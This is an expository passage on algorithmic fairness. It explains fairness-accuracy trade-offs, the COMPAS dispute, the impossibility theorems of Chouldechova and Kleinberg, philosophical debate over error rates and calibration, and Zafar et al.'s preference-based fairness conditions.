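Zhao and Gordon tested their lower bound on Adult, where the base-rate gap between men and women is 19.7 points. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features, and they penalized the first whenever the second succeeded. Raising the weight on this penalty made the features less informative about sex and brought the selection rates closer together. All figures except the weights are in percentage points, and the minimum is the base-rate gap minus the selection gap.

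| Weight on the penalty | Selection gap | Minimum sum of the two error shares | Actual sum | Wrong decisions overall | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 | 15.7 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 0.7 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 16.2 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The errors satisfy the bound but never come near it. The selection gap fell from 18.9 to 3.2 points while overall accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by a further 0.4. At a weight of 50, the network misclassified roughly 12.4% of the women, more than the 11.3% it would have misclassified by labelling every woman a low earner. The accuracy gap hardly changed at any setting. Zhao and Gordon attribute this to unpredictable outcomes and to differences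 between the best rules for men and women.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the loss in public safety instead. They trained a model on data about 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, using everything except race to predict violent reoffending within two years. A positive decision here means detention, which is bad for the defendant. They fixed the share detained at 30% and looked for the cut-offs that would prevent the most violent crime. A single cut-off detained 40% of the Black defendants and 18% of the white defendants. Among defendants who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of the Black defendants and 14% of the white defendants.

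With equal detention rates, 17% of the people detained were defendants whom the single cut-off would have released. Because the total number detained was fixed, the same number of higher-risk defendants went free, about 5 in every 100 overall. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9% with equal detention rates, 7% with equal false positive rates, and 4% with equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions.

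The same loss can look large or small depending on the unit. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants go free and 7 of them would commit a violent crime. A 9% rise in violent crime then means 0.63 extra crimes per 100 defendants. Since the number of detainees is fixed, each extra crime also means one more needless detention, so accuracy falls by about 1.3 percentage points. A judge might reasonably care more about the crimes and detentions than about accuracy.

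### One method in eight settings

A cost measured on one or two datasets may not carry over to others. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a tool from the open-source Fairlearn library in eight settings, which draw on seven independent data sources. The tool takes a trained model and chooses cut-offs for each group. The models were logistic regression, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and gradient boosting (trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones), though three settings omitted the random forest. Narla ran the tool on each model twice, once requiring equal benefit and once requiring equal error rates.

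The table shows the results of applying the equal-benefit requirement to gradient boosting. The selection gap is the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates among the groups, so its size does not depend on whether a positive is good or bad.

| Setting | Groups | Selection gap before and after (points) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all groups | Race | 85.7 → 57.1 | None |
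| COMPAS, groups of at least 30 | Race | 36.1 → 20.0 | |
| US census income, all groups | Race | 30.2 → 37.3 | At most 3.5 |
| US census income, groups of at least 30 | Race | 30.2 → 7.8 | |
| Law school records | Race | 34.2 → 1.4 | 15.9 |
| US health survey | Race | 9.2 → 1.3 | 7.1 to 13.3, depending on the model |
| School mathematics | Sex | 23.7 → 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Lending Club loans | Income | 2.4 → 1.8 | Not measured |
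| Farm loans | Business type | 0.9 → 3.1 | Not measured |

(The eighth setting uses the law school records again, with race among the model's inputs.)

Some of the accuracy loss in the last column comes from a change of objective and would have occurred without any fairness requirement. The original models used the standard cut-off, which is meant to maximize accuracy. Narla set up the Fairlearn tool to maximize balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally however rare one of them is. Narla acknowledges this but did not run the comparison that would separate the effect of the new objective from that of requiring equal benefit.

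In the Lending Club data, a positive is a predicted default, which is bad for the borrower. Before the change of aim, gradient boosting flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest, although they actually defaulted only 1.4 times as often. The change brought the ratio down to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, compared with under 4% before and an actual default rate of 20%, so low-income borrowers were flagged far more often than before. In farm lending, the share of businesses flagged rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. The original gap there was only 0.9 percentage points, partly because the model flagged so few businesses.

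Very small groups distorted some of the reported gaps. The COMPAS test data contained 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. A group of one has a selection rate of either 0% or 100%, so a single decision can set the highest or lowest rate. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap appeared to widen from 54.5 to 71.4 points with every group counted, but it narrowed from 38.5 to 18.7 points without groups of fewer than 30 people. Fourteen combinations of model and setting started with a gap above 20 points. The tool reduced the gap in 9 of them when Narla counted every group, and in 13 when Narla excluded the very small ones.

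The exception was the random forest in the mathematics data, where the gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. That model had memorised its training records, and the tool had set the cut-offs on those same records. When Narla set the cut-offs on records outside the training set, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

Narla mostly measured each gap only under the requirement aimed at it, so the study gives little evidence of how much of the error gap remains when the benefit gap is closed. The census data give some evidence on the reverse question, how much of the benefit gap remains when error rates are equal. Under equal error rates, gradient boosting predicted high income for Black respondents 83% as often as for white respondents, up from 72%. For multiracial respondents, the figure rose from 70% to 92%. Much of the difference in selection rates therefore disappeared without a direct requirement to remove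 it, but some remained, as expected when base rates differ.

### Why some studies find almost no cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that large disparities could be removed at almost no cost. They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places, so a positive decision was favourable:

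- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- advice for 1,000 school fundraising projects at risk of failure on the website DonorsChoose

The researchers equalised the true positive rate, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches, and kept the total number of places fixed. To imitate real use, they chose separate cut-offs for each group on one period's data and tested them on a later period. Before the adjustment, the Kansas models reached white people in need at a rate about 50% higher than other people in need, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities. Precision, the share of selected cases that were truly in need, changed by no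 more than one percentage point in any programme, which in Kansas is 5 of the 500 people selected.

These results are consistent with equal benefit reducing accuracy, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised true positive rates. A perfect classifier also equalises them, so the difference in base rates alone does not force any errors under this criterion.

When places are scarce, equal benefit need not cause extra errors. Suppose the bank in the running example can make only 200 loans and knows who would repay. To equalise true positive rates, it lends to 125 people in A and 75 in B, which is 25% of the repayers in each group. To equalise benefit, it lends to 100 people in each. Either way, every borrower repays and the bank turns away 600 repayers. The shortage already causes more errors than the base-rate gap would require, so equal benefit adds none. With imperfect predictions, the loss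 of accuracy depends on whether the people who gain places are about as likely to be true positives as the people they replace, as they evidently were in the four programmes.

A follow-up paper, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021), compared separate cut-offs with several alternatives on four policy problems. The alternatives included deleting the group attribute, resampling the training data in six ways, and adding a constraint during training. Only separate cut-offs consistently removed the disparities.

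Even without a shortage of places, equalising a different measure can also reduce accuracy only slightly. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) aimed to equalise positive predictive value between men and women in Californian income data, so that a prediction of high income would be equally reliable for both. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%, although the method did not guarantee exact equality on new data.

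Some kinds of equality still have a substantial effect on accuracy when the number of places is fixed. In Broward County, where the number of detainees was also fixed, equalising false positive rates raised estimated violent crime by 7%. With the separate cut-offs for each group that this required, 14% of the detainees were people whom a single cut-off would have released, and the same number of higher-risk defendants were released instead.

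## Why can a risk score not mean the same thing for both groups and also make equal errors?

The Broward County records became well known through a public dispute about the COMPAS risk tool. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right about the numbers. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can almost never have both equal error rates and equally reliable ratings.

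### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and race is not one of its inputs. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of defendants in ProPublica's sample with whether they reoffended over the next two years. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as high risk. A positive here is a prediction of reoffending, which is bad for the defendant.

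| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the counts behind the false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants as high risk. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) puts the full groups at 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. The predictive values in the last row follow from these figures.

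ProPublica based its charge on the two middle rows, and Northpointe based its defence on the last one. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that the scores were calibrated, since Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Some also thought a cut-off of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed considerably at 7.

### The equation behind the dispute

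Chouldechova showed that these four quantities are tied together. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The tool correctly labels *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) of them as high risk and wrongly labels *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the correct share of all high-risk labels, so the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

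FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, only the first factor differs between them. It is the odds of reoffending, which rise with the base rate. Suppose the predictive value is 60% and the false negative rate 35% in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
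| Would reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 332 | 254 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 221 | 169 |
| Would not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 28% |

In both groups, 40% of high-risk labels are wrong. The group with more reoffenders receives more of these labels, so it also receives more wrong ones. Because it has fewer people who would not reoffend, a larger share of them are wrongly labeled high-risk. If the tool instead had false positive and false negative rates of 35% in both groups, a high-risk label would be right 66% of the time in the group with more reoffenders and 54% in the other.

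The same equation explains the predictive values of 88.9% in A and 77.4% in B in the running example, where a positive is a loan and the error rates are equal. To make lending as reliable in B as in A while still approving 240 of B's repayers, the bank would have to reduce the number of B's defaulters it lends to from 70 to 30. B's false positive rate would then be 4.3%, compared with 10% in A.

A mistake in how ProPublica constructed its dataset illustrates which measures depend on the base rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the mistake had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also affected the predictive values, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which are each calculated among people with the same outcome.

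Equal predictive value is a weaker requirement than calibration in one respect, because it ignores the people with negative decisions. Suppose the bank never lends to anyone who would default, and refuses 20% of the repayers in each group. The predictive value is then 100% in both groups and the error rates are equal, although the base rates differ. But a refusal means different things in the two groups, because 100 of the 600 people refused in A would have repaid (17%), compared with 60 of the 760 in B (8%).

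A calibrated score does not guarantee equal predictive value either. If everyone above the cut-off in one group has a score of 90%, and everyone above it in the other has a score of 60%, the predictive values will be 90% and 60%. In the first version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) stated that calibration implies equal predictive value at any cut-off, but corrected this in the 2017 version.

### The theorem for calibrated scores

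Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within each group
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people whose true label is positive have the same average score in both groups
- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people whose true label is negative

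The two balance conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores instead of decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof starts by adding up all the scores in a group. If 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay, then their scores, written as fractions, add up to the number of repayers among them. The same is true at every other score, so if the scores are calibrated, the total for the whole group equals its number of repayers, which is 500 in A and 300 in B.

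Now suppose repayers score 80% on average in both groups. In A, their scores add up to 400, which leaves 100 for the 500 defaulters, an average of 20%. In B, the repayers' scores add up to 240, which leaves 60 for the 700 defaulters, an average of 8.6%. The bank therefore gives defaulters in A higher scores, on average, than defaulters in B.

In general, let *x* be the average score of negatives and *y* the average score of positives. Calibration requires

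(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*

which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If both balance conditions hold, the left side is the same in both groups. The right side is the odds of a positive label, which differ whenever the base rates do. The only way out is for *x* to be 0 and *y* to be 1, so that the ratio is undefined and the original equation holds for any base rate. That is perfect prediction.

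When base rates are equal, the bank can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the base rate as a score, although that score doesn't help it predict who will repay. More informative scores may also meet them. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including by human judgement, by chance or with knowledge of each person's group. When base rates differ, calibration alone rules out equal average scores, because each group's average must equal its base rate.

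Long notes that Hunter and Schmidt, writing about bias in psychological tests in 1976, had already observed that the two kinds of criteria almost always conflict.

### A picture of the conflict, and what one equal error costs

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) presents the proof as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the average score of people whose true label is negative, which serves as a false positive rate for scores. The vertical axis shows 100% minus the average score of people whose true label is positive, which serves as a false negative rate. All calibrated scores for a group lie on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − *p*)/*p*. The slope is 1 for A and 7/3 for B, so the lines meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect.

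The score that gives everyone in a group the base rate lies at the far end of that group's line. A more accurate calibrated score lies closer to the origin and so has less of both kinds of error. A bank that wants to equalize only one kind of error can therefore keep both scores calibrated by moving one group's score along its line, away from the origin. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information about a random share of one group, giving those people the group's base rate instead of their individual scores.

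In the example, defaulters' scores average 20% in A and 8.6% in B. To raise the average for B's defaulters to 20%, the bank would have to replace the scores of 53% of B's members with a flat 30%. The average score of B's repayers would fall from 80% to 53%, and nobody in A would gain. Pleiss and colleagues prove that, unless the bank can improve its predictions for A, no calibrated solution has lower error. They consider the method unsatisfactory because it equalises error by making predictions worse for one group, and because the bank ignores information about people picked at random.

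In tests, the loss from the adjustment depended on how good the original scores were. On the Adult dataset, Pleiss and colleagues equalised the false negative rates of men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. On heart disease data, they equalised a weighted sum of the two errors between middle-aged and older adults, which took little adjustment because the sums were already close. On COMPAS, they could not equalise false positive rates while keeping calibration, because even giving every white defendant the group's base rate as a score would not have produced errors as large as those for Black defendants. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that better data on the group with the larger errors would do more good than any adjustment.

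### How much small gaps help

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score nearly meets all three conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The approximation becomes exact as the violations of the conditions shrink to zero. The theorem does not show whether gaps that people would tolerate in practice, such as five percentage points, are small enough for this conclusion to apply.

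Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied that question in *The Possibility of Fairness* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They chose a tolerance for each measure and mapped the combinations of error rates that were then arithmetically possible, which they call the fairness region. They derived a formula for this region when the measures were false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, but had to map it by computer when predictive value replaced accuracy. Because base rates are known in advance, a practitioner can check whether a suitable model is arithmetically possible before training one. Many combinations were possible with small tolerances and a moderate difference in base rates. In experiments on five real datasets, they found models that achieved such combinations, especially when the number of places was small.

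Allowing error rates to differ slightly between groups can bring the predictive values closer together. When the base rates are 51% and 39%, and the false positive and false negative rates are 35% in both groups, the predictive values differ by about 12 points. If the error rates may differ by 5 points, the tool could have false positive and false negative rates of 37.5% in the first group and 32.5% in the second. The predictive values would then be 63% and 57%, which halves the difference, but the tool would make both kinds of error more often in the first group.

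The gaps can be smaller still when a tool labels few people high-risk. A tool that identified 40% of the reoffenders in each group, with false positive rates of 10% and about 6%, would have a predictive value of about 81% in both. All three measures would be within 5 points across the groups, but one group's false positive rate would still be 1.6 times the other's. Chouldechova's identity fixes this ratio whenever predictive values and false negative rates are equal, so labelling fewer people reduces the difference in points but not the ratio. ProPublica's complaint was about the ratio, because it objected that one rate was almost twice the other. Whether small gaps resolve the conflict therefore depends partly on whether one measures them as differences or as ratios. It also depends on whether predictions that accurate are possible with the available data, since a combination of rates can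 be arithmetically possible but unachievable in practice.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated how much total violation remains. Their result applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group. For yes-or-no outcomes,

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of positives − A's share of negatives)

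Miscalibration is the difference in outcomes between members of A and B who have the same score. Imbalance is the difference in scores between members of A and B who have the same outcome. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a person's score and their outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. The weights are larger where there are many people and the groups are evenly mixed.

The scores in the running example have a mean squared error of 0.08. Members of A make up 62.5% of the repayers and 41.7% of the defaulters, so the right side is 0.08 × 0.208, or about 0.017. The scores are calibrated and repayers in both groups have the same average score, so the whole amount comes from the 11.4-point difference between the average scores of defaulters in A and B.

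If the bank changes its scores without changing their accuracy, it can reduce one violation only by increasing another. If it makes the scores less accurate, the total violation grows. Elzayn and Goldin found this pattern in experiments on COMPAS, where standard fairness tools tended to reduce one violation while increasing another, and often increased the total. Models with more input features had lower errors and smaller totals. However, the total is a net figure, so violations in opposite directions cancel out, although the people affected may not regard them as cancelling.

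### Weaker conditions and other outcomes

One way to try to avoid the theorem is to replace calibration with a weaker condition, such as base rate tracking, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022. It requires only that the difference between the average score and the base rate be the same in every group, so a score that overstates everyone's risk can still satisfy it. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups of three people. Two people in the first group have the predicted property, and one person in the second does. Everyone in the first group scores 5/6 and everyone in the second scores 1/2. Both scores are 1/6 above the group's base rate, so they satisfy base rate tracking but not calibration.

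Even so, Stewart and colleagues proved that base rate tracking conflicts with the two balance conditions except under equal base rates or perfect prediction. If positives average *y* and negatives average *x* in both groups, then

gap in average scores = base-rate gap × (*y* − *x*)

Base rate tracking requires the gap between the groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates, so *y* − *x* must be 1. If the bank gave repayers an average of 80% and defaulters 20% in both groups, the average score would be 50% in A, which matches its repayment rate, and 38% in B, which is eight points too high. The conflict remains if the two groups must have the same ratio of average score to base rate instead of the same difference.

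The conditions can also be applied at different stages. Stewart and colleagues point to a 2020 proposal by Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the score to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the decisions based on it. Each score still means the same thing in both groups. But positive decisions will have different predictive values in the two groups unless one of the exceptions applies.

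The theorem can fail when the outcome is a quantity. Elzayn and Goldin give an abstract example that is easy to apply to lending. Suppose that borrowers repay anything from none to all of a loan, with every share equally likely, and that the bank can predict only whether a borrower will repay more than half. It gives a score of 75% to borrowers who will and 25% to the rest. One group makes up 90% of the higher-scoring borrowers and 10% of the lower-scoring ones, but among borrowers with the same score, the two groups repay alike.

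The average shares repaid are then 70% and 30%. A score of 75% still means the same thing in both groups, and two people who repay the same share always get the same score, so calibration and balance both hold even though the scores are far from perfect. The prediction is useful because the groups differ only in a way that the score fully captures.

Elzayn and Goldin also found that the impossibility returns if one group's share of the population rises or falls steadily with the outcome and average predictions never change faster than the outcome does. The lending example breaks the second condition, because the score jumps from 25% to 75% when repayment passes one half. Many prediction methods pull estimates towards the average, which makes such jumps less likely, so the exception may be rare in practice.

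### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

Chouldechova argues that error rates matter because they determine who bears a penalty. Suppose a court adds a year to the sentence of every defendant labelled high-risk. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average gap in sentence between the groups is that year times the difference in false positive rates, or about 2.6 months with ProPublica's figures. Among those who would reoffend, the difference in false negative rates produces a gap of about 2.4 months. Black defendants would serve longer on average than white defendants with the same future behaviour. In the 2016 version, Chouldechova found that false positive rates also differed by race among people charged only with misdemeanours who had similar criminal records, so differences in the seriousness of past offending do not fully explain the gap.

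Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In one example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so a B is wrong 20% of the time in either section. But among students who deserved an A, 10% in section 1 and 40% in section 2 got a B.

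A student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B can complain about the mistake. Long holds that this student has no reason to wish they had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded the paper the same way there. Long concludes that a difference between groups gives nobody grounds to complain of unfair treatment if it gives them no reason to prefer being in the other group.

Long's argument depends on what "the same way" means. If the teacher looks only at the paper, the student would get the same grade in either section, and the higher error rate in section 2 means that papers deserving an A were harder to recognise there. But if the teacher also treats being in section 2 as evidence of a weaker paper, the same paper might get an A in section 1 and a B in section 2. The student would then have good reason to prefer section 1, even if the grades were equally reliable in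 both sections. The argument is therefore strongest for tools like COMPAS that do not use group membership.

Long's second argument concerns the remedy of using separate cut-offs for the two groups. In the COMPAS case, this would usually mean detaining some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. The remedy may look attractive because it helps a disadvantaged group, but it would hurt that group if a high-risk label brought a cash payment instead of detention. Equal false positive rates would still require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, so some would miss out on the payment while white defendants with the same estimated risk received it. Long concludes that equal false positive rates cannot be a general requirement of fairness.

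Some people defend equal false positive rates as a kind of equal opportunity, arguing that people who would not reoffend should all face the same chance of detention. Long accepts this reasoning when everyone's future behaviour is known. For example, if 150 people all qualify for a trip with 120 places, a fair lottery gives each the same chance of going. But a judge does not know who would reoffend and can respond only to the evidence about each defendant.

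Long still thinks false positive rates can matter indirectly. Needless detention may do more harm in a community where it is common, and a high false positive rate can encourage damaging generalisations about a group. Both effects make each additional false positive worse, which could justify a higher cut-off for that group. This brings Long closer to Chouldechova, whose argument also concerns the effects of a policy. But Long's higher cut-off would depend on the size of those harms and would not necessarily make the rates equal.

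### Is calibration a requirement of fairness?

Long regards calibration as necessary when mistakes are equally harmful in both groups. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of reoffending for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and judges detained everyone with that score. Black defendants would face a 40% risk of needless detention, compared with 20% for white defendants. The judges would in effect be applying a lower cut-off for the chance of reoffending to Black defendants without knowing it.

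Calibration is not enough, however. A bank could ignore the credit histories of everyone in B, give them all a score of 30%, and still have a calibrated score. With a cut-off of 50%, it would refuse the whole group, including people with excellent records. Long recognises that members of a group can object to a calibrated procedure if it is needlessly inaccurate or if someone chose it to disadvantage them.

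Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that fairness requires calibration in some settings but not in others. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which normally requires that a practice leaves one group worse off than another. In their first case, a film service tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy each film. Each gains one unit from a film they like, loses one from a film they dislike, and gains nothing by skipping it, so they should watch any film with a probability above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob will sometimes watch films he should have avoided and miss others he would probably have liked. This leaves men worse off, which can happen even if error rates are equal, because some mistakes do more harm than others.

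In their second case, Loi and Heitz describe a judge who decides on parole using a label of high or low risk. The cut-offs for men and women differ to make error rates equal, so a high-risk label does not mean the same thing for both. Each prisoner who would not have reoffended but whom the judge keeps in prison counts as one unit of harm. Among prisoners who would not have reoffended, men and women face the same average harm, so Loi and Heitz see no discrimination.

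That conclusion depends on comparing only the people who would not reoffend, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge. The harm is unequal when averaged over everyone in each group. If the base rates are 51% and 39% and the false positive rate is 30% in both groups, the judge needlessly imprisons 14.7% of the first group and 18.3% of the second, because a larger share of the second group would not reoffend.

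Long's objection to separate cut-offs also applies to this judge, who keeps one prisoner in custody and releases another with the same estimated risk because they belong to different groups. Loi and Heitz judge the practice by how each group fares on average, while Long judges it by the risk each person faces given the available evidence. Loi and Heitz also describe a view that unequal error rates are wrong when they show that the decision-maker cares less about needlessly punishing one group. Long would share that concern but would look for evidence of it in the cut-offs, since error rates can differ even when the decision-maker weighs every mistake equally.

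## What if fairness means that each group prefers its own decisions to the alternatives?

Long tests for unfair treatment by asking whether anyone has a reason to wish they belonged to the other group. Zafar and colleagues had already applied a similar test to whole groups in 2017. They argued that equal benefit can rule out more accurate decisions that every group would prefer, and proposed fairness conditions based on what each group prefers.

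The idea comes from two parts of economics. In fair division, an allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share than their own. An uneven split of a cake can be envy-free if one person wants the icing and the other wants the fruit. In the bargaining problem, which John Nash analysed in 1950, two parties can share a gain if they agree on how to divide it. If they don't agree, each gets only a fixed fallback, called the disagreement point, so neither will accept less.

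### Preferred treatment and preferred impact

Suppose a bank uses one classifier, *f*, for group A and another, *g*, for group B. Write b(A, *f*) for the share of A that gets a loan under *f*. Preferred treatment, the condition based on envy-freeness, requires

b(A, *f*) ≥ b(A, *g*) and b(B, *g*) ≥ b(B, *f*)

Under this definition, neither group would get more loans if all its members applied as members of the other group. Their incomes and credit histories stay the same in this comparison, and only the classifier changes.

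Preferred impact, the condition based on bargaining, compares the bank's decisions with those of a given equal-benefit classifier, *e*:

b(A, *f*) ≥ b(A, *e*) and b(B, *g*) ≥ b(B, *e*)

Here *e* is the disagreement point. The groups may get different shares, as long as neither gets less than it would under *e*.

Preferred treatment relaxes treatment parity, the rule that a classifier must ignore group membership. If the bank uses one classifier for everyone, *f* and *g* are the same and the condition holds. The bank can therefore choose any classifier that treatment parity allows, along with many others, so its best achievable accuracy cannot fall. Similarly, preferred impact requires each group to benefit at least as much as it would under *e*. The classifier *e* itself meets this condition, so the most accurate classifier that meets it is at least as accurate as *e*.

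Zafar and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with 300 men and 300 women. A positive decision is favourable, and 100 of the men and 200 of the women are truly positive. One feature predicts the label for women and another predicts it for men. The best single rule with a straight boundary uses the women's feature, gives no man the favourable decision and is 83% accurate. If the single rule must also give both groups equal benefit, accuracy falls to 72% and 22% of each group get the favourable decision. Separate classifiers for men and women are always correct and give the favourable decision to 33% of the men and 67% of the women. These shares are larger for both groups than under equal benefit, and neither group would gain by using the other's classifier.

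The same illustration shows a weakness of preferred treatment. The rule that refuses every man satisfies it, because there is only one classifier, so the men have no other to envy. A bank could also satisfy it by applying one postcode rule to everyone, even if that rule happens to exclude most of group B. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) cites earlier work in economics showing that freedom from envy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

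### Training the classifiers

Standard training methods cannot use these conditions directly. They improve a classifier in small steps, but a slight move of the decision boundary usually leaves the number of people on the favourable side unchanged. The number changes only in jumps, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the boundary.

Zafar and colleagues replace the count with a ramp function, max(0, *d*), where *d* is the classifier's raw output, positive for people it approves and negative for people it refuses. A refused person adds nothing to the total, and an approved person adds more the further they are from the boundary. The training method minimises the usual prediction loss while keeping A's total under *f* at least as high as its total under *g* (for preferred treatment) or *e* (for preferred impact), and does the same for B. These constraints are not convex, so a solver can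 return a suboptimal solution. Zafar and colleagues use a heuristic designed for such constraints.

The ramp total is a rough substitute for the number of people approved. One person with an output of 3 adds as much as three people with outputs of 1. Doubling every weight in a linear classifier doubles the total without changing any decisions, although the prediction loss and a penalty on large weights discourage this. When Zafar and colleagues chose the strength of that penalty for real datasets, they counted actual decisions on held-out records and accepted violations of up to three percentage points. Under their "preferred" classifiers, a group can therefore still have a slightly lower approval rate than it would under another group's classifier.

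### What the experiments found

The first test used 20,000 simulated people, half of them truly positive, in two groups labelled 0 and 1. Zafar and colleagues compared unconstrained separate classifiers, a single equal-benefit classifier that ignored group membership, and separate classifiers that met one or both of the new conditions.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Benefit, group 0 | Benefit, group 1 | Who would gain by switching? |
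|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 87% | 16% | 85% | Group 0, to 20% |
| Equal benefit | 57% | 51% | 49% | Neither |
| Preferred treatment | 87% | 20% | 84% | Neither |
| Preferred impact | 76% | 58% | 86% | Group 1, to 96% |

Equal benefit left the classifier only seven points more accurate than a coin toss. Preferred treatment barely reduced accuracy, but it raised group 0's benefit by only four points, leaving it 64 points below group 1's. Preferred impact made a larger difference. The equal-benefit classifier had wrongly approved negatives in group 0 and wrongly refused positives in group 1, while the preferred-impact classifier made only the first kind of mistake. Group 1 would still have gained by switching to group 0's decision rule, but a classifier that met both preference conditions had about the same accuracy and benefits as one that met preferred impact alone.

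On a second simulated dataset, which needed curved boundaries, accuracy was 96% without constraints, 61% under equal benefit, 93% under preferred treatment and 84% under preferred impact.

These comparisons probably overstate what the bank gains by relaxing equal benefit. The equal-benefit classifier had to apply one rule to everyone, while the classifiers it was compared with had a separate rule for each group. Some of the difference between 57% and 76% may therefore come from using group membership. Zafar and colleagues did not test separate classifiers with equal benefit, which would have shown how much.

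They also used three real datasets: Adult, COMPAS and the New York police's records of street stops in 2012. They first balanced the police data so that half of the stops had found a weapon. In this dataset, a positive is a prediction that the pedestrian has no weapon, which they treat as favourable because the police would leave the person alone.

When the classifiers were trained without constraints, at least one group in each dataset would have gained by switching to the other group's classifier. Differences in base rates are a likely reason. A classifier trained on a group with few positives learns to reject most people, so members of that group may do better under a classifier trained on a group with more positives.

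Preferred treatment removed this envy and kept accuracy at about the unconstrained level, but at least one group received less benefit than it would have under the equal-benefit classifier. Preferred impact was more accurate than the equal-benefit classifier on all three datasets, and the gain was larger on the police data than on Adult or COMPAS.

Requiring both conditions gave better accuracy than equal benefit on COMPAS and the police data but slightly worse accuracy on Adult, where every accuracy was between 81% and 85%. In theory, the best classifier under both conditions should be at least as accurate as the best under equal benefit, because a single equal-benefit classifier already meets both conditions. The loss on Adult must therefore come from the training. Zafar and colleagues suggest that this is partly because each separate classifier is trained on only one group's records. The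 ramp function and the heuristic solver could also contribute.

### How much preferred impact gains when base rates differ

Zafar and colleagues do not calculate how base rates limit preferred impact, but the lending example can show this. Suppose again that the bank knows exactly who would repay, and that the base rates are 50% in A and 30% in B. A group's share of wrong decisions is then at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. Equal benefit requires both groups to have the same selection rate, while preferred impact requires only that neither group's rate fall below that shared rate.

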